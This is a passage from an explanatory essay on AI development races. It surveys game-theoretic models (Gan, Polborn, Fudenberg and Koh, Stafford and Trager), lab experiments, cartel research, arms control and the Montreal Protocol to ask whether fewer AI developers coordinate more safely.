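The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. It gains *r* from getting its payoff earlier and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5. The factor *N* − 1 is the number of rivals it could take the prize from.

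The lab weighs these gains against only 1/*N* of the value of a month, because Gan assumes that each lab produces 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. A lab that slows down alone therefore removes only 1/*N* of the danger that all the labs would remove together. Setting 1/*N* of the value of a month equal to the two gains and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle. The first term, *Nr*, grows with the number of labs because each lab counts a smaller part of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to beat. Each new lab also brings a business of its own, which makes the prize a smaller share of the total stakes, but this never outweighs the effect of the extra rivals.

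| Labs | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75 per cent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model itself produces only the difference between that row and the others. The risk stops rising at four labs because they have already moved all the computing power they can into research.

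Gan also runs the three-lab case with an initial risk estimate of 25 per cent. The hurdle then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The direction of the effect is more robust, but it requires the value of a month to rise as labs do more research. That may not happen if the takeoff is very short, because delay then exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer, which can cancel much of the benefit of what safety researchers learn in the meantime.

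If a common rule set one research share for all three labs, the hurdle would be *r* and the risk would be 6 per cent. The formula gives the same hurdle for a single lab. On that reading, the second lab adds 47 points of risk, the third 22 and the fourth 6. The pattern is stronger in Polborn's model, where a lone developer stays at a level it knows to be safe and danger begins only with a second. The two models disagree about the effect of a third developer, but in both the second adds most of the risk. Cutting the number of developers from ten to three, or from three to two, would not remove the risk that the second one adds.

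The hurdle also depends on things other than the number of labs. If a head start improved a lab's odds half as much, three labs would run a risk of 49 per cent, slightly less than the 53 per cent for two labs at the original sensitivity. Reducing the disadvantage of being behind can therefore lower the risk as much as removing a competitor.

### When each lab is a separate source of danger

Because Gan divides the hazard by *N*, a fourth lab adds no danger simply by existing. It makes the world less safe only by changing how fast everyone works. Gan's alternative version fixes the hazard per lab, so that four labs working at a given pace are a third more dangerous than three. The hurdle becomes

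3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

where the 3s come from the three-lab starting point. A lab now counts the same part of its own danger however many others there are, which removes one of the reasons to speed up as the field grows. The hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each one has somewhat *less* reason to race, much as in Polborn's model. But total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because the extra sources of danger outweigh the extra care.

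Gan and Polborn differ mainly in whether they treat each developer as a separate source of accidents. In both models, a developer in a large field may be more careful than one in a small field. Polborn's developers share a single threshold, so that care benefits the whole world. In Gan's model, each lab can cause its own accident, so the total risk also depends on the number of labs. If each developer independently runs a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 per cent with two developers and 40 per cent with ten. For ten to be as safe as two, each would have to cut its own risk to about 1 per cent.

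Real AI risks probably include both kinds. Developers train their models in similar ways, so if a method fails to control AI above some level of ability, it may fail for all of them. In that case, a tenth developer at that level adds little risk. But thefts of model weights and mistakes in testing happen separately at each company, so more companies mean more chances for them. The number of developers therefore matters less if the main danger is a shared technical failure than if it is a series of accidents.

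Similarity also has a drawback. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI and finds that those with more similar technologies are more likely to race to the bottom, releasing AI too early in order to beat their rivals. It also describes an opposite effect, in which firms wait so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. None of the three models of developer numbers includes this kind of waiting.

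### Publishing every finding at once

Gan describes one arrangement that would slow the labs to the pace a common rule would set, however many there are. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, they would all work from the same frontier, and a lab that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward by the same amount. It couldn't get ahead, so its odds of winning the prize would stay at 1/*N* and the contest term would disappear.

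The first term also shrinks, from *Nr* to *r*. One lab's research now changes the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, 1/*N*. The lab therefore weighs the full danger of a faster pace against the full benefit, as someone setting a rule for the whole industry would. In the three-lab example, removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, and full publication lowers it to 6 per cent.

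Bostrom's warning that openness tightens the race still holds for partial openness, because a lab can pull ahead unless all labs publish everything immediately. Part of the contest would return if labs kept some research private or delayed publishing it. With Gan's value of κ, a three-month delay would multiply a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.25. Publication also gives the findings to foreign rivals, an effect the model doesn't include.

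Each lab would be tempted to break a rule of full publication, because the first to keep a discovery secret would again have a chance to take the lead. Gan's result shows that a suitable rule can make the number of labs irrelevant to how fast they want to go, but the labs would still have to adopt the rule and keep it.

### Choosing between the models

There is little evidence for choosing between these models. Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct empirical evidence on technological races as limited, and their own experiment always matched two people, so it can't show what a third would do. The choice therefore has to rest on which assumptions fit the case. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, with its fixed pool of resources, suits a merger or a break-up, which rearranges existing chips and staff. It also partly suits a newcomer during a chip shortage, when one company's purchases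 leave less for the others. Gan's model is better for a developer that brings its own supply, such as a Chinese company using Chinese chips. Polborn's suits a danger that depends on how far any developer goes and hardly at all on how many get that far.

| | Polborn | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who triggers disaster** | Whoever builds the most powerful AI, with one unknown threshold for all | The firm that reaches AGI, if it has spent too little on safety | Any lab during the takeoff, with the labs' hazards adding up |
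| **How resources scale** | No limit, and power costs nothing | A fixed pool that more firms divide | Each new lab brings its own computing power |
| **How the prize is shared** | One winner, with better odds for more powerful AI | The first firm to reach AGI wins | One winner, with better odds for earlier arrival |
| **Effect of adding a developer** | Risk falls beyond two, if the keenest developer's prize value is at most 1 | Risk rises, and above a critical size firms race at an expected loss | Risk rises from 53% to 75% to 81%, but the number stops mattering if labs publish everything at once |

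## When can rivals hold back without an enforcer?

In the race models described so far, the risk of disaster with just two developers can be anywhere from zero to 75 per cent, so something besides the number of developers must matter a great deal. A government that could punish careless developers would help, but rivals can also hold back without an enforcer if each expects that racing ahead would leave it worse off.

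### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat careful development as a game between two companies. A company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone goes fast and *d* if both go fast. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice when

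*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

In a prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough. In a stag hunt, *a* is greater than *c*, and the company needs a minimum level of trust:

*p* > (*d* − *b*)/(*d* − *b* + *a* − *c*)

With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 2 and 1), the minimum is 50 per cent. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, which means a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs, so that less trust is needed:

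| Condition | Example of a change to the stag hunt | Minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth 5 instead of 3 | 25% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone is worth 1 instead of 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Going fast together is worth 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

The number of companies is not on the list, although trusting ten rivals is harder than trusting one. The gap between the leading companies matters more directly. When it is small, each company gains more by cheating and knows that its rivals do too, so trust also falls. Customers who pay extra for safe products already raise the payoffs *a* and *b*, and liability for accidents already lowers *c* and *d*.

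Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a further reason to cooperate, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would weaken this reason, since rivals might not get a later chance to retaliate. They also describe two schemes in which American industries regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible explanation is that the nuclear scheme has an enforcer, since a federal regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

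### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down by themselves. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

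Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or pauses to let safety and its rival catch up, sometimes after pressing on for a while. Once both firms are level with each other and the threshold, they advance at speed *g*. If they are too far above the threshold, they race even in the pacing pattern, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

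Each firm's profits grow at a rate *k* when it develops at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate *h* when its rival does. Which patterns are equilibria depends on how these rates compare with the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold:

| Hazard | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*k* − *h*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*k* | Pacing only |

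The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the risk to them, and neither would stick to pacing. If the hazard is larger, both would be better off pacing, but each may still race if it expects the other to.

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader is on the threshold, it can avoid all danger by slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up. It gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*k* by doing so, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds this amount. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't avoid the danger this way, because the rival would cross the threshold anyway.

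The two limits are (1 − *g*)*h* apart. The more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, the wider the range of hazards in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *k* is 2, *h* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If a unit of time is a year, profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race and 1.6-fold when both pace. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and the firms would race at any lower hazard. They accept such high risks partly because racing is so profitable in this example, and halving both *k* and *h* would halve the limits. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

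Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 at any distance above the threshold. With *k* and *h* as before, racing is the only equilibrium when *g* is a quarter, racing and pacing are both equilibria when *g* is a half, and pacing is the only equilibrium when *g* is three quarters. Safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, as well as reducing the danger directly. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. Patience also helps in that case, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

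In another example, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm with a small lead is on the threshold, and the effective hazard (an average that allows for danger growing with distance) is 0.9. If the firm races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current yearly profit. If it slows down but the rival keeps racing after catching up, they are worth 0.340. If the rival paces once it has caught up, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join in. Such a small chance is enough because the leader sees at once what its rival does and can go back to racing.

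Cooperation that benefits both firms isn't always good for safety or for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the firms can base their choices on the whole history of the game, both can sometimes earn more than they would by pacing. The firms do this by taking long turns at risky development above the threshold, each trusting the other to give it a turn later.

The model also has no finish line, so a firm that cheats has to live with a racing rival for as long as both survive. This makes the threat of retaliation effective. The threat would be much less effective if one breakthrough could settle the contest. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Moniz Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that when the prize is near, players who ignore safety are bound to win. When the prize is distant, society would even gain from more risk-taking under some conditions.

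### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not immediately see that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between development and release. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen until the lag has passed. By the time its rival responds, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, since neither can go faster than full speed.

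The table applies their formula to the same example (*k* = 2, *h* = 1 and *g* = ½), with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3:

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1 month |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 70% | Any |

The figures in months assume that one unit of time is a year, but the pattern holds without that assumption. When the hazard is only a little above the lower limit, even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. With any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, track their internal models.

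Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities seems to contradict this, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn about a rival to reward its restraint or punish its cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

Even without agreements, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive in their late stages or in well-understood fields, and less so early on. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could predict fairly accurately when it would have a bomb,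 and it then spent heavily to get one sooner. It had also entered the war by then, so the greater certainty may not have been the main reason for the spending.

They also compare two cases in which a rival was close behind. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival raced to match it. The cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about safety because a hurried satellite launch endangered few people, and South Africa's neighbours may have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known.

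The two results suggest that AI companies should be selective about what they reveal. A company could let inspectors confirm that it is keeping to a limit on training without telling its rivals how capable its best model is. The rivals would then know whether to keep holding back, but would learn little about how small a cut in safety would put them ahead. This works best when the limit is on something inspectors can measure separately from capability, such as computing power. If the limit is on capability, confirming that a company has kept to it also reveals roughly how capable its models are.

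### Sharing technology with a rival that stays out

In the pacing pattern, the leader gives up its lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader keeps its lead in exchange for sharing technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

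In the model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, which come at random. Each discovery has immediate benefits and a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also carries a risk of accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting alone, which usually means racing.

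The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both benefit from fewer accidents. But a laggard very close behind would rather race, and a leader very far ahead has little reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works when the gap is two discoveries. It fails at one because the laggard refuses, and at three or more because the leader refuses.

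A medium-sized gap isn't always necessary. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they bring a great deal, no gap makes agreement possible. Between these extremes, higher stakes can make agreement easier, even though a bigger prize usually makes a race worse. In the example, winning is worth 1 in each later period and losing is worth −4. If losing were worth −1 instead, the leader would worry less about a race and would not share at any gap.

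Sharing technology with a laggard can keep it out of the race where paying it would fail. While the leader pays, its lead keeps growing, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before then, and a leader that foresees that response will stop paying even sooner, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race.

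Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can survive even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Such research costs money and may cause an accident that exposes it. If the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating isn't worth it. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result about lags because here the honest laggard already gets most of the benefits without doing the research.

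The model is based on a real case, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that asked them to give up the bomb without getting anything in return, and the final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. But the treaty is an imperfect example of restraint without an enforcer, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its members and a country caught cheating risks retaliation. Stafford and Trager also cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were *more* likely to seek weapons, although one of the studies found that joining the treaty made this less likely.

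A similar bargain over AI would face two further difficulties. A reactor is clearly different from a bomb, but an older AI system may contain much of what a laggard needs to build the next one. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will reach the breakthrough first. In the model, it accepts this because it would probably lose the race anyway, but a government that feared domination by its rival might prefer a small chance of winning to the bargain.

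### How pairs of people behaved

These models assume that players work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race, in the two-player experiment described earlier. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. If a winning or tied player had a setback, they lost everything they had earned in the race.

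A game was expected to last nine rounds. The table compares what players could expect from two simple ways of playing with how often people chose the unsafe step after the first round:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

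At 10 per cent risk, players had nothing to gain by cooperating, because two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones. At 90 per cent, two careful players could expect more than eight times as much as two reckless ones, yet people were, surprisingly, no more careful than at 60 per cent. One reason may be that players were tempted to cheat a little. In a nine-round game at the highest risk, a single unsafe step against a safe opponent would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

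That doesn't fully explain the result. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which of four simple strategies would be equilibria. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move, while at 60 per cent the equilibrium strategies started with an unsafe step. People's choices didn't reflect this difference. The 10 per cent group chose the unsafe step more often, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added that group later. About 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

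The opponent's previous step mattered more. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would choose an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe step half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time. The estimated effect of falling behind was weak in the fullest analyses and reversed direction in a simpler one. Together, the measured factors explained only a small part of people's choices.

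Unlike the strangers playing for £2, a company deciding whether to delay a model has a board, customers and regulators, and can talk to its rivals, make public promises and let in inspectors. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agreement would hold. But it does support one assumption behind the threat of retaliation, that people tend to answer recklessness with recklessness. Because of the same habit, a company that wrongly believes its rival has sped up may start a race that neither wanted.

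### When both sides fear disaster

Some people are more hopeful about AI races because fear of a shared disaster can turn a race into a stag hunt, in which developers need reassurance more than penalties. Askell and colleagues point out that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because anything that solves the dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazards has the same structure, where both firms prefer pacing but may still race because they distrust each other.

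The argument's weak point is its assumption that both developers fear disaster and that each knows the other does. A developer that thinks the danger is small may still be in a prisoner's dilemma and go fast whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt with a minimum trust of 50 per cent, suppose a fearful developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival would go fast regardless. Even if it is 80 per cent sure that a fearful rival would be careful, the chance of a careful rival is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, so it goes fast. Two fearful developers that make this calculation about each other will race, although both would have preferred to be careful.

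Public statements do little to solve the problem. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They may all mean it, but a developer planning to race would have good reason to say the same, since it would gain most if its rivals slowed down.

A developer could be more convincing if it did something that would set a committed racer back a lot, such as opening its internal work to outside evaluators or slowing down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead loses only about 1.5 per cent of the value of its future profits if it slows down and its rival keeps racing. In return, it learns what kind of rival it has, provided the rival can't hide its progress in the meantime.

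## What do cartels, treaties and experiments show about group size?

Much of the economic research on group size supports the idea that small groups coordinate more easily. The best-known argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson.

### Olson's argument

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, because a member who pays for something that benefits the whole group bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $10 and is worth $30 in total to a group whose members benefit equally. In a group of two, each member gets $15, so either would pay for the project alone. In a group of five, each gets $6, so nobody would, although the group would gain $20 overall. Olson concluded that the members of a large group will not act in their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal,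 unless someone forces them to or rewards those who help.

Small groups do better than large ones, but Olson expected most of them to do less than would be best for the group. He also noticed that the members with the most at stake tend to do the work for the rest, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If work that costs 10 brings five members a total benefit of 30, and they share it equally, each gains only 6 and none will do the work alone. If one member gets half the benefit, that member gains 15 and will do it alone.

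The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson's claim about size holds only if the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. In one of their examples, a university department shares computer terminals, and half its members want to use one at any given time. A $500 terminal meets a fifth of the need in a department of ten but only a fiftieth in a department of 100, so a buyer in the larger department gets much less for the money. A bridge, by contrast, costs the same however many people cross it, and for goods like this a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay. If one person in 100 would pay the full cost of a network connection, a group of ten has a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance.

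AI safety involves both kinds of good. A published safety technique takes the same resources to develop whether three developers use it or 30, so having more developers may produce more such techniques. But each developer has to restrain itself, and its restraint achieves less when many others carry on. Olson's pessimism about large groups applies mainly to restraint.

### The threat of a price war

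Members of a cartel, a group of rivals that agree to raise prices or limit output, also have to restrain themselves. Suppose *N* firms sell the same product, and any one of them could supply the whole market. If they all charge the monopoly price, they share a total profit of Π each period. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost Π for one period. The others then start a price war that leaves everyone with no profit from then on.

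Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Staying in the cartel is worth

(Π/*N*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(*N*(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth Π. The firm therefore stays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of cartel research, explains that an extra member reduces each firm's share of the cartel's profits but leaves the gain from cheating unchanged.

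This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect small groups to do better. But δ also depends on the length of a period, which here means the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond. For firms that discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives these limits:

| Time before rivals respond | Largest cartel that can last |
|---|---|
| One month | 126 firms |
| One year | 11 firms |
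| Two years | 5 firms |
| Five years | 2 firms |
| Eight years | None |

A cartel of 100 firms that catches cheats within a month is stable, while a cartel of three that takes five years is not.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

The best evidence for the small-group view comes from experiments. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, put people in groups of two to five. Each person played a firm and repeatedly chose how much to produce. Higher total output lowered the price for everyone. Whatever the number of firms, their combined profit was highest at half the output at which it would fall to zero. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, two firms together produce two thirds of that zero-profit output, and four firms produce four fifths.

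Although the players could not talk to each other, some pairs colluded by keeping their output below the equilibrium level. Groups of three tended to produce about the equilibrium amount. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that hardly any profit was left.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) confirmed the pattern in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, where they combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two more with 368 participants. Tacit collusion, or cooperation without an explicit agreement, fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

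One reason for the pattern is that when a market has more firms, each has less to gain from colluding compared with cheating, as in the cartel formula. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports an experiment that held these incentives constant while varying the number of firms, and found that the number had no direct effect on collusion.

Communication also changes the results a great deal. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that firms that set prices earned more when they could talk, regardless of how many firms there were. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets of two, four and six firms with and without non-binding written messages. Two firms colluded more easily than four or six when they couldn't send messages, but the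 number of firms made no significant difference when they could.

In the laboratory, collusion collapses with three or more firms, yet real cartels of that size succeed. *Institutional Authority and Collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) calls this the "collusion puzzle". Communication may help to explain it. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990, and all of them held face-to-face meetings.

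### How long real cartels last

In the older studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, the average duration of cartels ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many collapsed within a year, and some survived for decades. Having few members did not guarantee that a cartel would last. Three or four railways in the American Midwest formed a cartel three times in the late nineteenth century, and it lasted 1.7 years on average. Swedish brewers, who numbered between 23 and 193, maintained one cartel for 50 years after earlier attempts had failed. Among the American cartels that the legal scholar Richard Posner studied, 52 per cent of those with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of the larger ones.

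The 81 more recent cartels lasted 8.1 years on average and had between two and 35 members, with a mean of 7.4. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how various features changed the rate at which these cartels collapsed from within, including cases where a member confessed to the authorities in return for amnesty:

| Feature | Rate of collapse |
|---|---|
| Members who sell too much compensate the others under an agreed scheme | 86% lower |
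| A trade association helps to run the cartel | 78% lower |
| One additional member | 6% lower, but not statistically significant |
| A member earns too little to cover its interest payments | 3.4 times as high |
| Members have retaliated against cheating | 4.1 times as high |

The last row suggests that durable cartels seldom need the price war that the formula relies on. It doesn't show that retaliation destroys cartels, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. Many of the 81 cartels tolerated a little cheating, and a third had compensation schemes. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company that had sold far more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others.

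These figures can't settle whether small groups coordinate better, because they cover only cartels that formed and, in the newer study, only those that the authorities caught. Connor (2011) reports that the great majority of cartels have fewer than ten members, so large groups may struggle mostly to reach an agreement at all. Firms in very concentrated industries may also collude without a formal cartel, in which case the data omit some successful small groups. Levenstein and Suslow found that a trade association or a government always played a key role in recent international cartels with more than about six members. This evidence doesn't refute Bostrom's comparative claim, but the number of members is a poor predictor of how long an agreement will last.

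Cheating among members was also a less common cause of failure than the theory predicts. Of 50 cartel episodes that historians and economists had studied in detail, competition from outsiders ended just over a third, disputes over the terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended three. Some broader studies attribute about half of all failures to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together. Of the 81 recent cartels, cheating ended six, outsiders ended seven, and the authorities broke up most of the rest.

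The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outsiders can make an agreement worthless. Chinese producers outside the cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members gave up the agreement in 1994. Leading AI developers that agreed to pause would face a similar threat from those behind them, even if the leaders were few and all kept to the agreement.

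### Two superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union were the smallest possible group, and their governments could negotiate openly. They banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, but they did not agree to limit their nuclear forces until 1972, when they had roughly 40,000 warheads between them. That agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until it reached about 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

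By 1972, the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting a large American lead, as it would have during the missile build-up around 1960. Each country could also now count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the 1972 agreements relied on this instead of inspections inside each country. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, which helps explain why the two countries limited launchers first.

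This history is still consistent with two parties coordinating better than five. A third superpower might have made the 1972 agreements harder to reach, because each country would have had to allow for two rivals' missiles when accepting a limit on its own. The two countries also avoided nuclear war, and having only one main opponent may have made each crisis easier to manage.

### Nearly every country

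The Montreal Protocol is the opposite case. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries signed the protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

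The economist Scott Barrett analyses the Montreal Protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Countries have an incentive to free ride on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, because those that stay out get the same protection as those that pay for it. CFC production could also move to countries outside the treaty, undoing the members' cuts. The Protocol dealt with both problems by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later also had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing products containing CFCs from them.

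The effect of such a rule depends on how many countries have already joined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 countries. Joining costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and trade with each other country in the affected goods is worth 0.1. Members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If *k* of the other 99 countries have joined, a country gets 0.1*k* − 4 by joining and 0.1(99 − *k*) by staying out. Once *k* reaches 70, every remaining country does better by joining. Below that number, members do better by leaving, so the treaty would collapse.

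This is a stag hunt again, but a larger membership makes the agreement more stable, because under the trade rule each extra member increases what a country loses by staying out. In the cartel formula, a larger membership makes cheating more tempting. To get past the tipping point, the Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it. Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade was credible because the restrictions also benefited members by stopping their CFC industries from moving abroad.

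The Protocol also succeeded for reasons other than its trade rules. Richer members set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs, and China and India, which had stayed out, joined soon afterwards. The United States also had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. Its government estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and would cost $21 billion. The United States was the kind of dominant member that Olson expected to act for the rest of a group.

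CFC production was concentrated in a few chemical companies, with the American company DuPont making about a quarter, and this surely made the first agreement easier. But CFCs were a mature technology, so many other countries could have started making them, and a deal among the existing producers would have left those countries free to do so. The Protocol needed nearly every country to join, and the trade restrictions and the fund gave them reasons to.

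### How far the comparison with AI holds

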